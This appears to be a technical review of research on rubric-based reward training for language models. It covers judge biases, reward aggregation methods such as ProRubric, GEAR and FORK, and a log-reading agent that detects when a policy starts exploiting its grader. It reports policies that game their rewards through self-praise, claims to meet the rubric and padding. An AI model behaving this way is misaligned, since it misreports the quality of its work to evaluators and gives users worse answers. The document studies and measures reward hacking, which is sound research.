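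How often the policy shows the habit at the start may matter more. The policy has 100 rewarded examples of the warm closing to learn from but only 15 of self-praise, a difference the odds ratio doesn't capture. CHERRL suggests that two of the preferences went unexploited because the behaviors they reward are rare. A polite blessing is unusual in a reply to a formatting task, as is a rigid three-part layout in medical advice. The paper predicts that the policy would find these too with enough training, but it doesn't extend the runs to check.

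Their own tests with other bonus sizes also weaken the case for the odds ratio. They repeated the HealthBench run with planted words and the VerInstruct run with a planted format at bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and calculated each odds ratio over the first 30 and the first 60 updates. The format had the higher odds ratio in five of the six comparisons, yet the policy always exploited it later than the words. The two runs use different datasets, and the format is harder to write, so the odds ratio may still matter among habits that are equally easy to produce. But the paper's claim that the relationship holds at every bonus size is too strong.

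### A format the policy found hard to write

Most habits spread quickly once exploitation began. On HealthBench, the share of answers with the planted words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 updates. The format on VerInstruct spread more slowly, taking about 140 updates to go from 20% to 30%, and raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed that pace.

To find out why, the researchers told the untrained Qwen3-4B what each biased judge rewarded and counted how often it complied in 300 attempts. It used the rewarded words 100% of the time, the tone 98.7% and self-praise 95%, but the format only 66%. They conclude that a habit spreads slowly if the policy has trouble producing it.

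By that reasoning, a more capable policy would exploit preferences for elaborate formatting faster, because it could produce the layout reliably from the start. Qwen3-4B's limited ability would then have protected it, rather than anything in the reward. This is plausible, but it rests on one format in one successful run, and the researchers trained no larger policy. Difficulty may also be only part of the reason, since a model that succeeds two times in three should have plenty of rewarded examples to learn from. Mahmoud and colleagues and Yang and colleagues compared policy sizes earlier, but did not look at formatting separately.

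### Damage to the answers, and how to notice it

The planted preferences also made the policies somewhat worse at the task. The table gives scores on the benchmark closest to each training set. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Training reward | IFBench, after VerInstruct | HealthBench, after HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean rubric judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
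| Planted words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Planted self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Planted format | 27.3 | not exploited |
| Planted tone | not exploited | 43.2 |

Self-praise took the longest to emerge and did the most harm, leaving the policy well below its starting point on both tests. The preferences for certain words and tone on HealthBench erased much of the gain from training but left the policy slightly better than before. A preference for friendly closings is annoying but fairly harmless by comparison.

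A general comparison of answers would not reliably have caught this. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained on the clean reward and 10.3 for the starting model. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the planted biases. When a judge works without a rubric, a drop in score is therefore stronger evidence of reward hacking than the lack of a drop is evidence against it, at least for habits of tone.

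They also built an agent that reads the training logs to find when exploitation starts. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the clean scores. Huang and colleagues had searched the highest-scoring answers for tricks. The agent also compares early answers with late ones, measures how common a suspicious pattern is at different points in training, and narrows down when it spreads. It found all six cases. Its errors in dating them totalled 120 updates, 82 of them from the slow-spreading format. A simpler monitor that looked at sampled updates one at a time missed all three HealthBench cases. An offer of further help looks innocent in a single answer and is suspicious only when most answers end with one.

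This kind of check costs about five cents per run, which is cheap enough for routine use. It was less reliable at identifying causes. In the run with planted warm closings, the agent identified the cause as padding with commentary. The published evaluation also covers only the six exploited runs, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### How strong natural biases are

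CHERRL shows that a policy can keep optimising for a judge's preferences while a rubric with explicit criteria supplies the rest of the reward. The design almost guaranteed this result, because the bonus lies outside the rubric and no criterion can reduce it. In an ordinary rubric reward, a preference for self-praise affects the score through mistaken verdicts on particular criteria, so an answer that already meets them all gains nothing from praising itself, whereas in CHERRL it still gains 0.5. The researchers also didn't give a holistic judge the same preferences, so their results don't show which kind of grader is more vulnerable.

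One experiment gives some idea of how large the effect is when nobody plants it deliberately. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of preparing a model for rubric training on RubricHub's science prompts. In the baseline, the model imitates finished answers from a larger teacher model that saw the rubric. In the paper's own method, the model writes the answers itself, and the teacher, which also sees the rubric here, supplies its probabilities for each next word. Both models then train on the same kind of rubric reward, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

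After 600 updates, a search for set phrases flagged 75.2% of the baseline's answers and 1.7% of the other policy's for referring to the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length. On a prompt requiring a derivation from statistical physics, the baseline wrote that it had presented the derivation, that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks and gave 0.648 to the other policy's answer, which contained actual equations.

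Wang and colleagues had the same judge mark the flagged answers again, with an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone. The baseline's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other policy's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The baseline lost about 0.57 points per flagged answer, slightly more than CHERRL's planted bonus of 0.5. The planted bonus is therefore not unrealistically large, at least for a policy trained over hundreds of updates to make the claims that raise its score. An ordinary model's occasional self-praise would probably mislead the judge less.

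A single sentence in the judge's instructions removed much of the false credit, so this exploit may be easy to fix once someone notices it. Other results in the paper make the size of the correction less certain. GPT-4o-mini also had instructions to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text for criteria about content, but it scored the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the baseline at 0.682 and 0.815. Those scores may come from earlier checkpoints, before such claims became common, or GPT-4o-mini may still have accepted claims that Qwen3-32B rejected.

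The contrast between the two policies also suggests that the reward alone doesn't determine whether a policy learns to praise itself. Wang and colleagues note that the baseline learned from answers written to satisfy a rubric. If some of those answers included claims to meet the rubric, the policy started with the habit, and training only had to make it more frequent. Developers who use such answers to prepare a model could remove the self-descriptions first, though the paper doesn't test whether that would be enough.

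## Is length the cause? ProRubric and the way criteria are added up

Medical policies trained on additive rubric rewards write much longer answers, and judges that don't see the rubric usually like those answers less. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the September 2026 paper that introduced ProRubric, tests whether length is the cause by shortening the answers. It also tests keeping the same criteria but no longer adding up the verdicts one by one. Shortening the answers barely improved them, while changing the aggregation recovered up to 38% of the loss. The researchers attribute the loss to the weighted sum, but their results leave more room for length and gaps in the rubrics as causes than that conclusion suggests.

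### Higher coverage, worse decisions

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts for 300 GRPO updates, with three random seeds and a small model, Doubao-mini, as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then gave the trained models' HealthBench answers two scores, coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the benchmark's conversation-specific criteria. Appropriateness is the score on its physician-consensus criteria, which concern the main decision and were not used in training.

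Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. Appropriateness also fell, from 62.5 to 29.5, in the 8-billion-parameter version. In a repeat of the smaller runs, most of the drop came within the first 50 updates, so stopping a run early would not have avoided it. Yang and colleagues saw their reference scores decline much later in training.

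One test prompt reads only "My baby has a fever." Physicians wrote two criteria for it. One requires a referral that has the right urgency and isn't buried in text, and the other requires the answer to ask for missing details or cover the likely scenarios. The policy's 10,890-character answer met neither criterion.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgments on such criteria match those of physicians almost as often as physicians' judgments match one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced F1 score). Appropriateness also fell when other judges scored it, but the size of the drop varied. It fell from 33.7 to 14.4 with GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, and only from 78.0 to 69.8 with Doubao-lite, which comes from the same family as the training judge.

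### How extra items buy back a missed decision

Under a weighted sum, an answer that gets the main decision wrong can earn the points back elsewhere. The researchers call this compensation. In an invented example, a user's father had slurred speech for ten minutes and now feels fine. He may have had a mini-stroke, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that needs emergency assessment. Answer A is short and correctly recommends emergency assessment. Answers B and C instead recommend an appointment next week and add other information.

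| Group | Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to do | Get emergency care now | 10 | met | not met | not met |
| What to do | Note when the symptoms began | 3 | met | met | met |
| Cause | Names a mini-stroke | 6 | met | met | met |
| Cause | Explains the risk of a full stroke | 5 | not met | not met | met |
| Tests and prevention | Mentions a brain scan | 4 | not met | met | met |
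| Tests and prevention | Mentions an ultrasound of the neck arteries | 4 | not met | met | met |
| Tests and prevention | Mentions blood pressure | 4 | not met | met | met |
| Tests and prevention | Mentions smoking | 4 | not met | not met | met |
| | Additive reward | | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| | Grouped reward | | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The additive reward ranks A, the only safe answer, last. The grouped reward gives credit for a group only when the answer meets every criterion in it, so B gets no credit for its scattered facts and falls below A. C still scores higher than A because it completes two groups and the group scores are added together.

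Grouping changes what a policy gains by getting better at one criterion. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an answer meets criterion $i$, $w_i$ its weight, $w_G$ the total weight of its group $G$, and $W$ the weight of the whole rubric. If the criteria are independent, the expected reward rises with $p_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{w_i}{W} \ \text{ (additive)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{w_G}{W}\prod_{j\in G,\, j\neq i} p_j \ \text{ (grouped)}.$$

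For the ultrasound, the additive rate is 4/40, or 0.10. With grouping, it is 0.05 if the policy meets each of the other three criteria in the group half the time, and 0.40 if it always meets them. Grouping therefore favours covering a topic fully over covering part of it. But it can also lower the reward for the main decision. If the policy mentions the time of onset only half the time, advice to seek emergency care adds 0.16 to the reward with grouping and 0.25 without.

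The researchers measured these incentives before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the additive reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a paraphrase changed it. Medical rubrics have around 30 criteria, so the average criterion is worth about three points, and naming one item must often have earned credit for more than one criterion. The small loss from deleting the advice suggests that the judge often still gave credit for it after the deletion or had not given credit for it before.

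Adding correct and relevant material that no criterion asked for produced a larger increase in the additive reward, 22.7 points. An additive reward can rise only when the judge credits another criterion, so either this material overlapped with the rubric or the judge gave credit that wasn't earned. The incentive to write more therefore doesn't come only from adding up the criteria.

Compensation is a fault only if some criteria matter more than their weights reflect. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines the true ranking of answers by how many criteria they meet, and by that standard B and C are better than A.

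### Shorter answers, new weights and a KL penalty

To find the cause of the loss, the researchers varied one part of the training at a time. The table shows averages over three seeds, except for the untrained model.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Additive, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
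| Additive, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Additive, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Additive, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, implicit aggregation | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Halving the response limit to 4,096 tokens made answers 42% shorter and raised appropriateness by 1.1 points, which is less than the variation between seeds. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the policy gives the right advice and only needs to stop sooner. Length could still be a cause, because the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Among the policies whose medical answer lengths the researchers published, those averaging under 5,000 characters all scored at least 41.7 on appropriateness,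 and those above 9,000 scored at most 43.1. But the policies with shorter answers had mostly learned less too, so we can't separate the effect of length from the effect of training. Limiting answers to 3,000 characters in a run with no KL penalty would have been a stronger test.

In another comparison, both the additive and the ProRubric policy had to answer within 2,048 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged their answers without seeing a rubric. ProRubric won 83% of the decided pairs in medicine and 79% in science. The limit probably cut off more of the additive policy's answers, which are normally longer, so this comparison doesn't fully control for length either.

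The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, removed the credit for formatting and duplicates, and replaced the credit for needless tests with small penalties. Appropriateness did not change. This is evidence against the explanation that the weights were simply wrong, but critical criteria made up only 13.5% of the list, so most of the credit still came from other items even after the tripling.

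With the additive reward, a KL penalty helped only when it nearly stopped the policy from learning. At 0.01, coverage fell and appropriateness barely changed. At 0.04, appropriateness rose back to 49.3, but coverage was less than two points above the untrained model's. With a penalty of 0.01, ProRubric kept almost half of its gain in coverage and lost only six points of appropriateness, and its answers were half as long as without the penalty. A developer who cared about readers might prefer this run to any unpenalised run in the table.

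The training data alone don't cause the collapse. RubricHub comes with example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, and a model trained only to imitate them reached an appropriateness of 66.3 and a HealthBench score of 35.1. Picking the best of six optimizes against a rubric far less than 300 updates of reinforcement learning do, so a rubric can be good enough to select examples and still fail as a reward. The result also depends on the quality of the model that wrote the examples. However, imitation lowered the score on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points.

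### The same criteria without the sum

Two of the runs changed only how the judge handled the list. For the grouped reward, the judge saw each group's original criteria and was told that all of them must hold. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering 32% of the 28.1 points lost. The seeds varied widely, from 31.9 to 38.8, but the lowest was above the best additive run, which scored 28.4.

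With implicit aggregation, where the judge gives one score for the whole list of criteria, appropriateness reached 36.7 and varied little between seeds. With the 8-billion-parameter policy, appropriateness was 47.6 under implicit aggregation, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the additive reward.

This result weakens one argument for rubric rewards, which is that a developer can inspect and weight separate verdicts. In these medical runs, the policy did better when the judge scored each answer as a whole, with the list as background, instead of giving separate verdicts. The list may still be valuable, because Gunjal and colleagues had found that much of a rubric's benefit came from information about what a good answer contains, which an implicit judge also has. The comparison doesn't include a judge without the list, so it can't show whether holistic scoring alone would do as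 well.

Answers still averaged 10,700 characters under implicit aggregation, so it didn't solve the length problem. The KMed report found a much larger difference in length between the two rewards. The two studies used different policies and judges, and a holistic score limits length only to the extent that its judge marks long answers down.

The implicit judge also did more than combine the same criteria differently. The table shows how edits to the untrained answers changed each reward, in points out of 100.

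| Edit to the answer | Additive | Grouped, same wording | Implicit | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

No criterion forbids the needless test, but the implicit judge took off 4.5 points for it, so it evidently applied standards missing from the rubric. Implicit aggregation may have helped partly by filling such gaps. These edits don't test whether it also rewarded polish or confidence.

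None of the rewards changed much when the key advice was missing. Grouping removed the reward for naming things, but it didn't increase the reward for the decision. The formula above predicts this when the other criteria in the decision's group are hard to meet.

### Groups with failure clauses

ProRubric goes further and rewrites the rubric. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. It then rewrites each group as a paragraph describing what a good answer achieves. The paragraph ends with a failure clause, which states when an answer earns nothing for that group. During training, the judge gives one yes-or-no verdict per group. Each group has the combined weight of its original criteria, and the reward is the weighted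 share of groups that pass.

In one training prompt, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric reduces them to four groups.

| Group | Weight | The answer fails if it ... |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | omits urgent evaluation or advice not to eat or drink, or treats the case as non-urgent |
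| Possible causes | 118 | lists only harmless causes, doesn't explain how the two pains are linked, or gives a definite diagnosis |
| Expected tests | 36 | doesn't outline the tests, or omits CT scans of both regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon or ends without a safety summary |

An answer that misses the emergency can still earn three-quarters of the reward. Most of the failure clauses here also penalize omissions, such as a missing closing summary, and none covers excess or a referral buried in text. So ProRubric can stop a policy from collecting isolated facts, but this rubric encourages long, complete answers.

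The results fit that reading. ProRubric reached 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage, beating the additive reward on both. One policy trained with it answered the prompt about the baby with a fever in 5,277 characters and met both physician criteria. But ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, more than three times the untrained model's, and appropriateness stayed 17 points below its level at the start of training. On 35 medical prompts where the researchers appended a large amount of extra material, ProRubric's reward rose by 48.8 points and the additive reward by 41.4. By this measure, ProRubric rewards added substance at least as much as the additive reward does.

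In medicine, rewriting the criteria has no clear advantage over simpler changes. Implicit aggregation, which rewrites nothing, gave practically the same result as ProRubric. When GPT-5.6-luna scored appropriateness, grouping the unchanged criteria gave 22.4, implicit aggregation 21.6 and ProRubric 20.3, compared with 14.4 for the additive reward. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered ProRubric's score by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between seeds.

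Strict pass-or-fail grading isn't essential either. Giving each group of criteria one of four grades resulted in an appropriateness score of 36.3. Merging all the criteria into a single group gave 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5. With only one verdict for the entire answer, all eight answers to a prompt received the same reward about two-thirds of the time, which gives GRPO no training signal.

### Other ways to limit compensation

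Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, also fault the weighted sum, for a somewhat different reason. Some criteria deserve credit only if another one holds. An answer shouldn't earn points for using evidence well if the evidence is false, for example. Their method, GEAR, has a language model mark such dependencies in each rubric before training, then discounts the dependent criterion. If the judge gives a criterion the probability $p_i$ and its prerequisite the probability $p_j$, the criterion counts as

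$$q_i = p_i\,\big[p_j + (1-p_j)\,\lambda\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of credit that survives when the prerequisite fails, 0.2 for a strong dependency. If the judge puts the use of evidence at 0.9 and its truth at 0.2, the credit falls from 0.9 to 0.32.

Lv and colleagues compared the rewards on medical, writing and legal benchmarks, with three runs for each setting. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, GEAR raised the average score from 66.4 to 72.6. A version that removed all credit when a prerequisite failed scored 64.0, below the plain sum. They attribute this to noisy judges, because one wrong verdict wipes out valid credit. The grouped medical rewards didn't show this weakness, but they succeeded on appropriateness, whereas these benchmarks mostly measure how well an answer meets a rubric. In a blind comparison, human annotators preferred GEAR's answers to the additive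 policy's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. This supports the case against the sum but doesn't show whether GEAR's answers were better than the model's answers before training.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a stricter rule for questions about images. The whole reward drops to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, so extra details can't make up for a basic mistake. Most of their tasks have a final answer that a program can check, which makes the rule much safer than it would be for medical advice.

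### Four domains and two judges

ProRubric also trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing. To compare the domains, DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked answers to 200 prompts from each on four general criteria: whether the answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, avoids unnecessary or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also compared the additive policy's answers with the untrained model's, without a rubric. The last two columns leave out ties and pairs where a judge's choice changed when the order of the answers was reversed.

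| Domain | Change on general criteria, additive | Change, ProRubric | Untrained model preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (%) | Untrained model preferred, GPT-5.6-luna (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Medicine is the only domain where both judges preferred the untrained model, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro's preference was fairly mild. Of 300 pairs, it chose the untrained model in 136 and the trained one in 71, and had no stable preference in 93.

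In science, the judges gave opposite verdicts on the same kind of answer. Training had raised coverage on ResearchQA from 51.8 to 62.9, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the more complete answers better despite their length. When it graded the trained policy's winning answers on the general criteria, at most 1% met the criterion against unnecessary material, compared with 35–42% of the untrained model's answers. That criterion accounts for about nine of the 12 to 13 points lost on these prompts. The science answers therefore lost points largely because they were less concise, and whether they got worse overall depends on how much a reader values a fuller survey. Because the general criteria already penalise excess, they can't show that length is harmless in itself.

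The judges also disagree about ProRubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to ProRubric in 33% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80%. The claim that ProRubric loses less than the additive reward is therefore much safer than the claim that it improves on the untrained model.

Part of the difference between domains may come from what the rubrics reward. Naming an item raised scores by 7.3 points in medicine and 2.4 in dialogue, but had no detectable effect in writing or in science, where a criterion might require a full derivation. Adding unrequested substance raised scores in all four domains, including by 10.8 points in science and 18.9 in writing. Judging by these gains, writing should have gotten worse too, but it improved, and the researchers don't explain why. Requests for stories and essays may call for more text, and the untrained model scored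 lowest in writing.

The aggregation matters less in science than in medicine. In science, implicit aggregation recovered between 0.5 and 3.2 points, depending on the seed, compared with an average of 7.5 for ProRubric. In dialogue, it recovered more than five points in every run. The science rubrics were also much shorter, averaging 7.5 criteria, and included some negative weights, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the subject or the style of rubric made the difference.

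### Missing criteria or a faulty sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed the same reversal to what rubrics leave out, since nearly all the weight rewards including something. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a rival explanation, that the reversal comes from summing the criteria. Its evidence shows that missing criteria don't fully explain the reversal, because grouping the same criteria helped without adding any. But one of its further experiments also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation.

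The researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. It weighed as much as an average ProRubric group, so with four groups it made up a fifth of the total. With the additive reward, the criterion raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as regrouping the original list did, and coverage rose slightly. Appropriateness also rose from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric and from 36.7 to 44.1 with implicit aggregation.

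The new criterion alone gained 8.2 points, ProRubric alone gained 10.8, and together they gained 17.1. Because the combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, the two explanations describe largely different faults. They disagree only about which fault matters more, and in medicine the effects are of similar size. A reward can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers, and a criterion that covers it has limited effect if other items can make up the lost points. Ryu and colleagues address both problems by scoring unnecessary and incorrect sentences and combining that score with coverage through a harmonic mean, so that high coverage can't offset low precision.

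The added criterion is close to what the physician criteria check, so its success is less surprising. The training judge marked it as unmet for 54% of the untrained model's answers, for 82% after the researchers added rubric terms, and for only 57% after they deleted the key sentence. The criterion therefore mainly penalized extra detail, and doing so improved the score for making the right decision. Even with this criterion and ProRubric combined, answers averaged 9,200 characters and appropriateness was 11 points below the untrained model's. Length probably explains some of that remaining gap, since neither change brought answers close to their original length.

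## A direct comparison with a holistic judge: the FORK experiments

Comparing a rubric-trained policy only with the model it started from leaves open whether a different grader would have kept the answers shorter. Ryu and colleagues tested this more directly in a paper published in October 2026. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same medical prompts with each of several rewards, including one from a holistic judge. Answers grew to 3.8 times their original length with the standard rubric reward and to 1.5 times with the holistic judge. With the researchers' own reward, FORK, answers were about as short as with the holistic judge and covered more of the rubric.

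### One model, several rewards

All the medical runs started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used GRPO on 12,519 RubricHub prompts. Each run made three passes over the prompts in batches of 128, for about 290 updates. The training judge was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which the researchers chose from five candidates because its verdicts on 40 answers correlated best with the majority verdicts of three frontier models.

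GPT-5.4 evaluated the finished policies. It marked coverage against the rubric, then, without the rubric, compared each answer with the starting model's. The comparison used the judging instructions of Mahmoud and colleagues, which penalise padding.

| Training reward | Mean length | Coverage (%) | Win rate over starting model (%) | HealthBench coverage (%) | HealthBench win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
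| None (starting model) | 2,432 | 22.6 | – | 13.4 | – |
| Standard rubric reward | 9,195 | 35.7 | 3.1 | 25.9 | 7.1 |
| OnlineRubrics | 8,736 | 38.7 | 10.6 | 25.7 | 22.1 |
| Universal criteria added | 8,457 | 37.6 | 4.3 | 26.1 | 18.5 |
| Heavier absence-based criteria | 9,106 | 36.4 | 8.5 | 25.7 | 6.3 |
| Holistic preference | 3,584 | 27.5 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 71.6 |
| FORK | 3,533 | 32.5 | 68.0 | 25.2 | 74.1 |

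FORK raised the win rate to 68.0%, from 3.1% with the standard rubric reward. The abstract understates this difference because it gives the starting point as 10.6%, which is the result for OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria during training. Its HealthBench comparison, from 22.1% to 74.1%, has the same problem.

Ryu and colleagues don't state the unit of length. It can't be tokens, because the context limit was 2,000 tokens. It is probably characters, since Mahmoud and colleagues measured a similar 2,086 characters for the same starting model on medical prompts. At four to five characters per token, the limit corresponds to 8,000–10,000 characters. The four policies with additive rewards averaged between 8,457 and 9,195, so many of their answers probably reached the limit. They might have written more under a higher limit, so the small differences in length between them mean little.

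In one sample, a user asks whether allergies can cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The standard policy answers, signs off as "Qwen" and starts again, three times over. It suggests the antihistamine cetirizine four times, and the printed text stops in the middle of a sentence about a decongestant, either because the limit cut the answer off or because the researchers trimmed it. A coverage reward doesn't penalize starting again, which gives the policy another chance to meet a criterion it missed.

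### Why two simple corrections failed

The two universal criteria added to every rubric required that every part of the answer be needed, with no repetition or padding, and that every claim be correct. They shortened answers by 8% and left the win rate at 4.3%. Fixed criteria had looked more promising in Rezaei and colleagues' experiments and in the ProRubric experiments, where the added criterion carried about a fifth of the total weight.

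Two more items carry little weight in a medical rubric that already has about 30. Their strict wording may have weakened them further. If all 16 answers to a prompt contain at least one unnecessary sentence, they all fail the criterion, and it has no effect on which answers the update favours. A criterion with several grades, or one that counts unnecessary sentences, would distinguish a slightly padded answer from a very padded one.

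The other correction was the reweighting that Mahmoud and colleagues had proposed as a test. The training judge raised the weights of absence-based criteria, and its instructions let it give an important one several times the weight of the heaviest item in the original list. Answers became only 1% shorter. The win rate rose to 8.5% on RubricHub prompts but fell slightly on HealthBench.

This result agrees with the ProRubric experiments, where new weights didn't help either. It is weaker evidence against the view that rubrics leave too much out, because RubricHub's medical rubrics contain few absence-based criteria, and a heavier penalty for a particular false claim doesn't reduce padding. The judge also set the new weights separately for each answer, based partly on whether that answer had broken the rule, so two answers to the same prompt could have different weights. This may have added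 noise to the reward.

### What the holistic judge knew

The holistic judge compared each new answer with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. It read the full rubric, including the weights, and scored both answers from 1 to 7 on coverage, correctness and necessity before choosing one. This method is closer to implicit aggregation than to asking a judge which answer it prefers, so the policy's win rate of 65.4% doesn't establish that holistic judges resist length hacking better than rubrics do.

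The reward also closely resembled the evaluation. Both compared the policy's answer with one from the starting model, and both used the same scale for factual errors. Necessity in the training instructions closely matches conciseness and relevance in the evaluation. A policy trained this way should do well on this test, whatever its general quality.

The holistic policy's coverage was lower, at 27.5% compared with 35.7% for the standard reward. It gained only 4.9 points, compared with 13.1 from standard rubric training. On HealthBench it gained 9.4 points, compared with 12.5. A win earns the same reward however large the improvement, so once a policy usually beats the starting model, the reward does little to encourage more useful content.

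A simpler holistic judge may well do worse. Rezaei and colleagues used one that saw no rubric, and it brought no gain after length correction. Ryu and colleagues did not test such a judge or train a Bradley-Terry reward model, so their results don't show whether rubric rewards lengthen answers more than the learned reward models they were meant to replace.

The most informative comparison is between the holistic judge and the universal criteria. Both used the same judge model and rubric, and both covered necessity and correctness. The policy won 4.3% of comparisons when these qualities were two more items in a sum, and 65.4% when they were two of the three main considerations in an overall verdict. This suggests that adding up the criteria lengthens answers more than having a rubric does. The starting model's short answer may also have helped, by giving the holistic judge something concise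 to compare with.

### How FORK scores an answer

FORK combines coverage with precision, the share of sentences in an answer that are both necessary and correct. The judge model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence, leaving out greetings, headings and transitions. For each criterion that the answer meets, it then lists the units that supply what the criterion asks for. Those units share one point of credit equally. If $K_j$ units address criterion $j$, and $m_{ji}$ is 1 when unit $i$ is one of them and 0 otherwise, the unit's total credit is

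$$c_i = \sum_{j:\,K_j>0} \frac{m_{ji}}{K_j}.$$

The judge then sets one credit threshold for the whole answer. The threshold is lower for questions that call for a list, because many sentences may legitimately share one criterion. Units at or above the threshold count as necessary, unless they only repeat an earlier necessary unit. In a separate step, the judge checks each unit's facts against its own knowledge, and a single false claim fails the whole unit.

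Let $N_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ is necessary and $C_i$ be 1 if it is correct, and let $n$ be the number of units. With $R$ as the coverage, the precision $P$ and the reward $F_\beta$ are

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i C_i, \qquad F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

This is a weighted harmonic mean, so a high value of one part can't make up for a very low value of the other. A $\beta$ above 1 gives coverage more influence. The FORK row in the table above uses $\beta = 1$.

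In an invented example, a user has burned a finger on a hot pan. The rubric gives 10 points for cooling the burn, 6 for covering it, 9 for saying when to see a doctor and 5 for suggesting a painkiller. The judge sets the threshold at 0.5 and marks an eight-sentence answer as follows.

| Sentence | Credit | Necessary? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes. | 0.5 | yes | yes |
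| 2. Cover it loosely with cling film. | 1 | yes | yes |
| 3. See a doctor if it is larger than your hand. | 1 | yes | yes |
| 4. Take paracetamol if it hurts. | 1 | yes | yes |
| 5. Cooling it with water for 20 minutes is very important. | 0.5 | no, repeats 1 | yes |
| 6. Burns are common kitchen injuries. | 0 | no | yes |
| 7. Butter helps the skin to heal. | 0 | no | no |
| 8. Take off any rings before the finger swells. | 0 | no | yes |

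The next table compares the full answer with two shorter versions.

| Answer | Additive reward | Precision | FORK, β = 1 | FORK, β = 1.25 | FORK, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences 1–3 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Sentences 1–4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All eight | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

The additive reward is the same for the second and third answers, and it ranks the padded answer above the three-sentence one. FORK rewards the useful sentence about paracetamol and lowers the score when the other four are added. But the advice about rings is good, and FORK counts it as unnecessary only because no criterion covers it. Gaps in the rubric therefore do more harm under FORK, because it penalises helpful content that the rubric's writers forgot, while an additive reward would only leave it unrewarded.

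The formula also reduces the incentive to guess. Suppose an answer has 20 units, 10 of which count, and a coverage of 0.35. The policy could add a sentence that might meet a criterion worth 3% of the total weight. With an additive reward, any chance of success makes the sentence worth adding. With FORK at $\beta = 1$, success raises the reward by 0.029 and failure lowers it by 0.008, so adding the sentence raises the expected reward only if the chance of success is above about 22%. This threshold falls to 17% at $\beta = 1.25$ and 8% at $\beta = 2$.

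### What the precision score contributes

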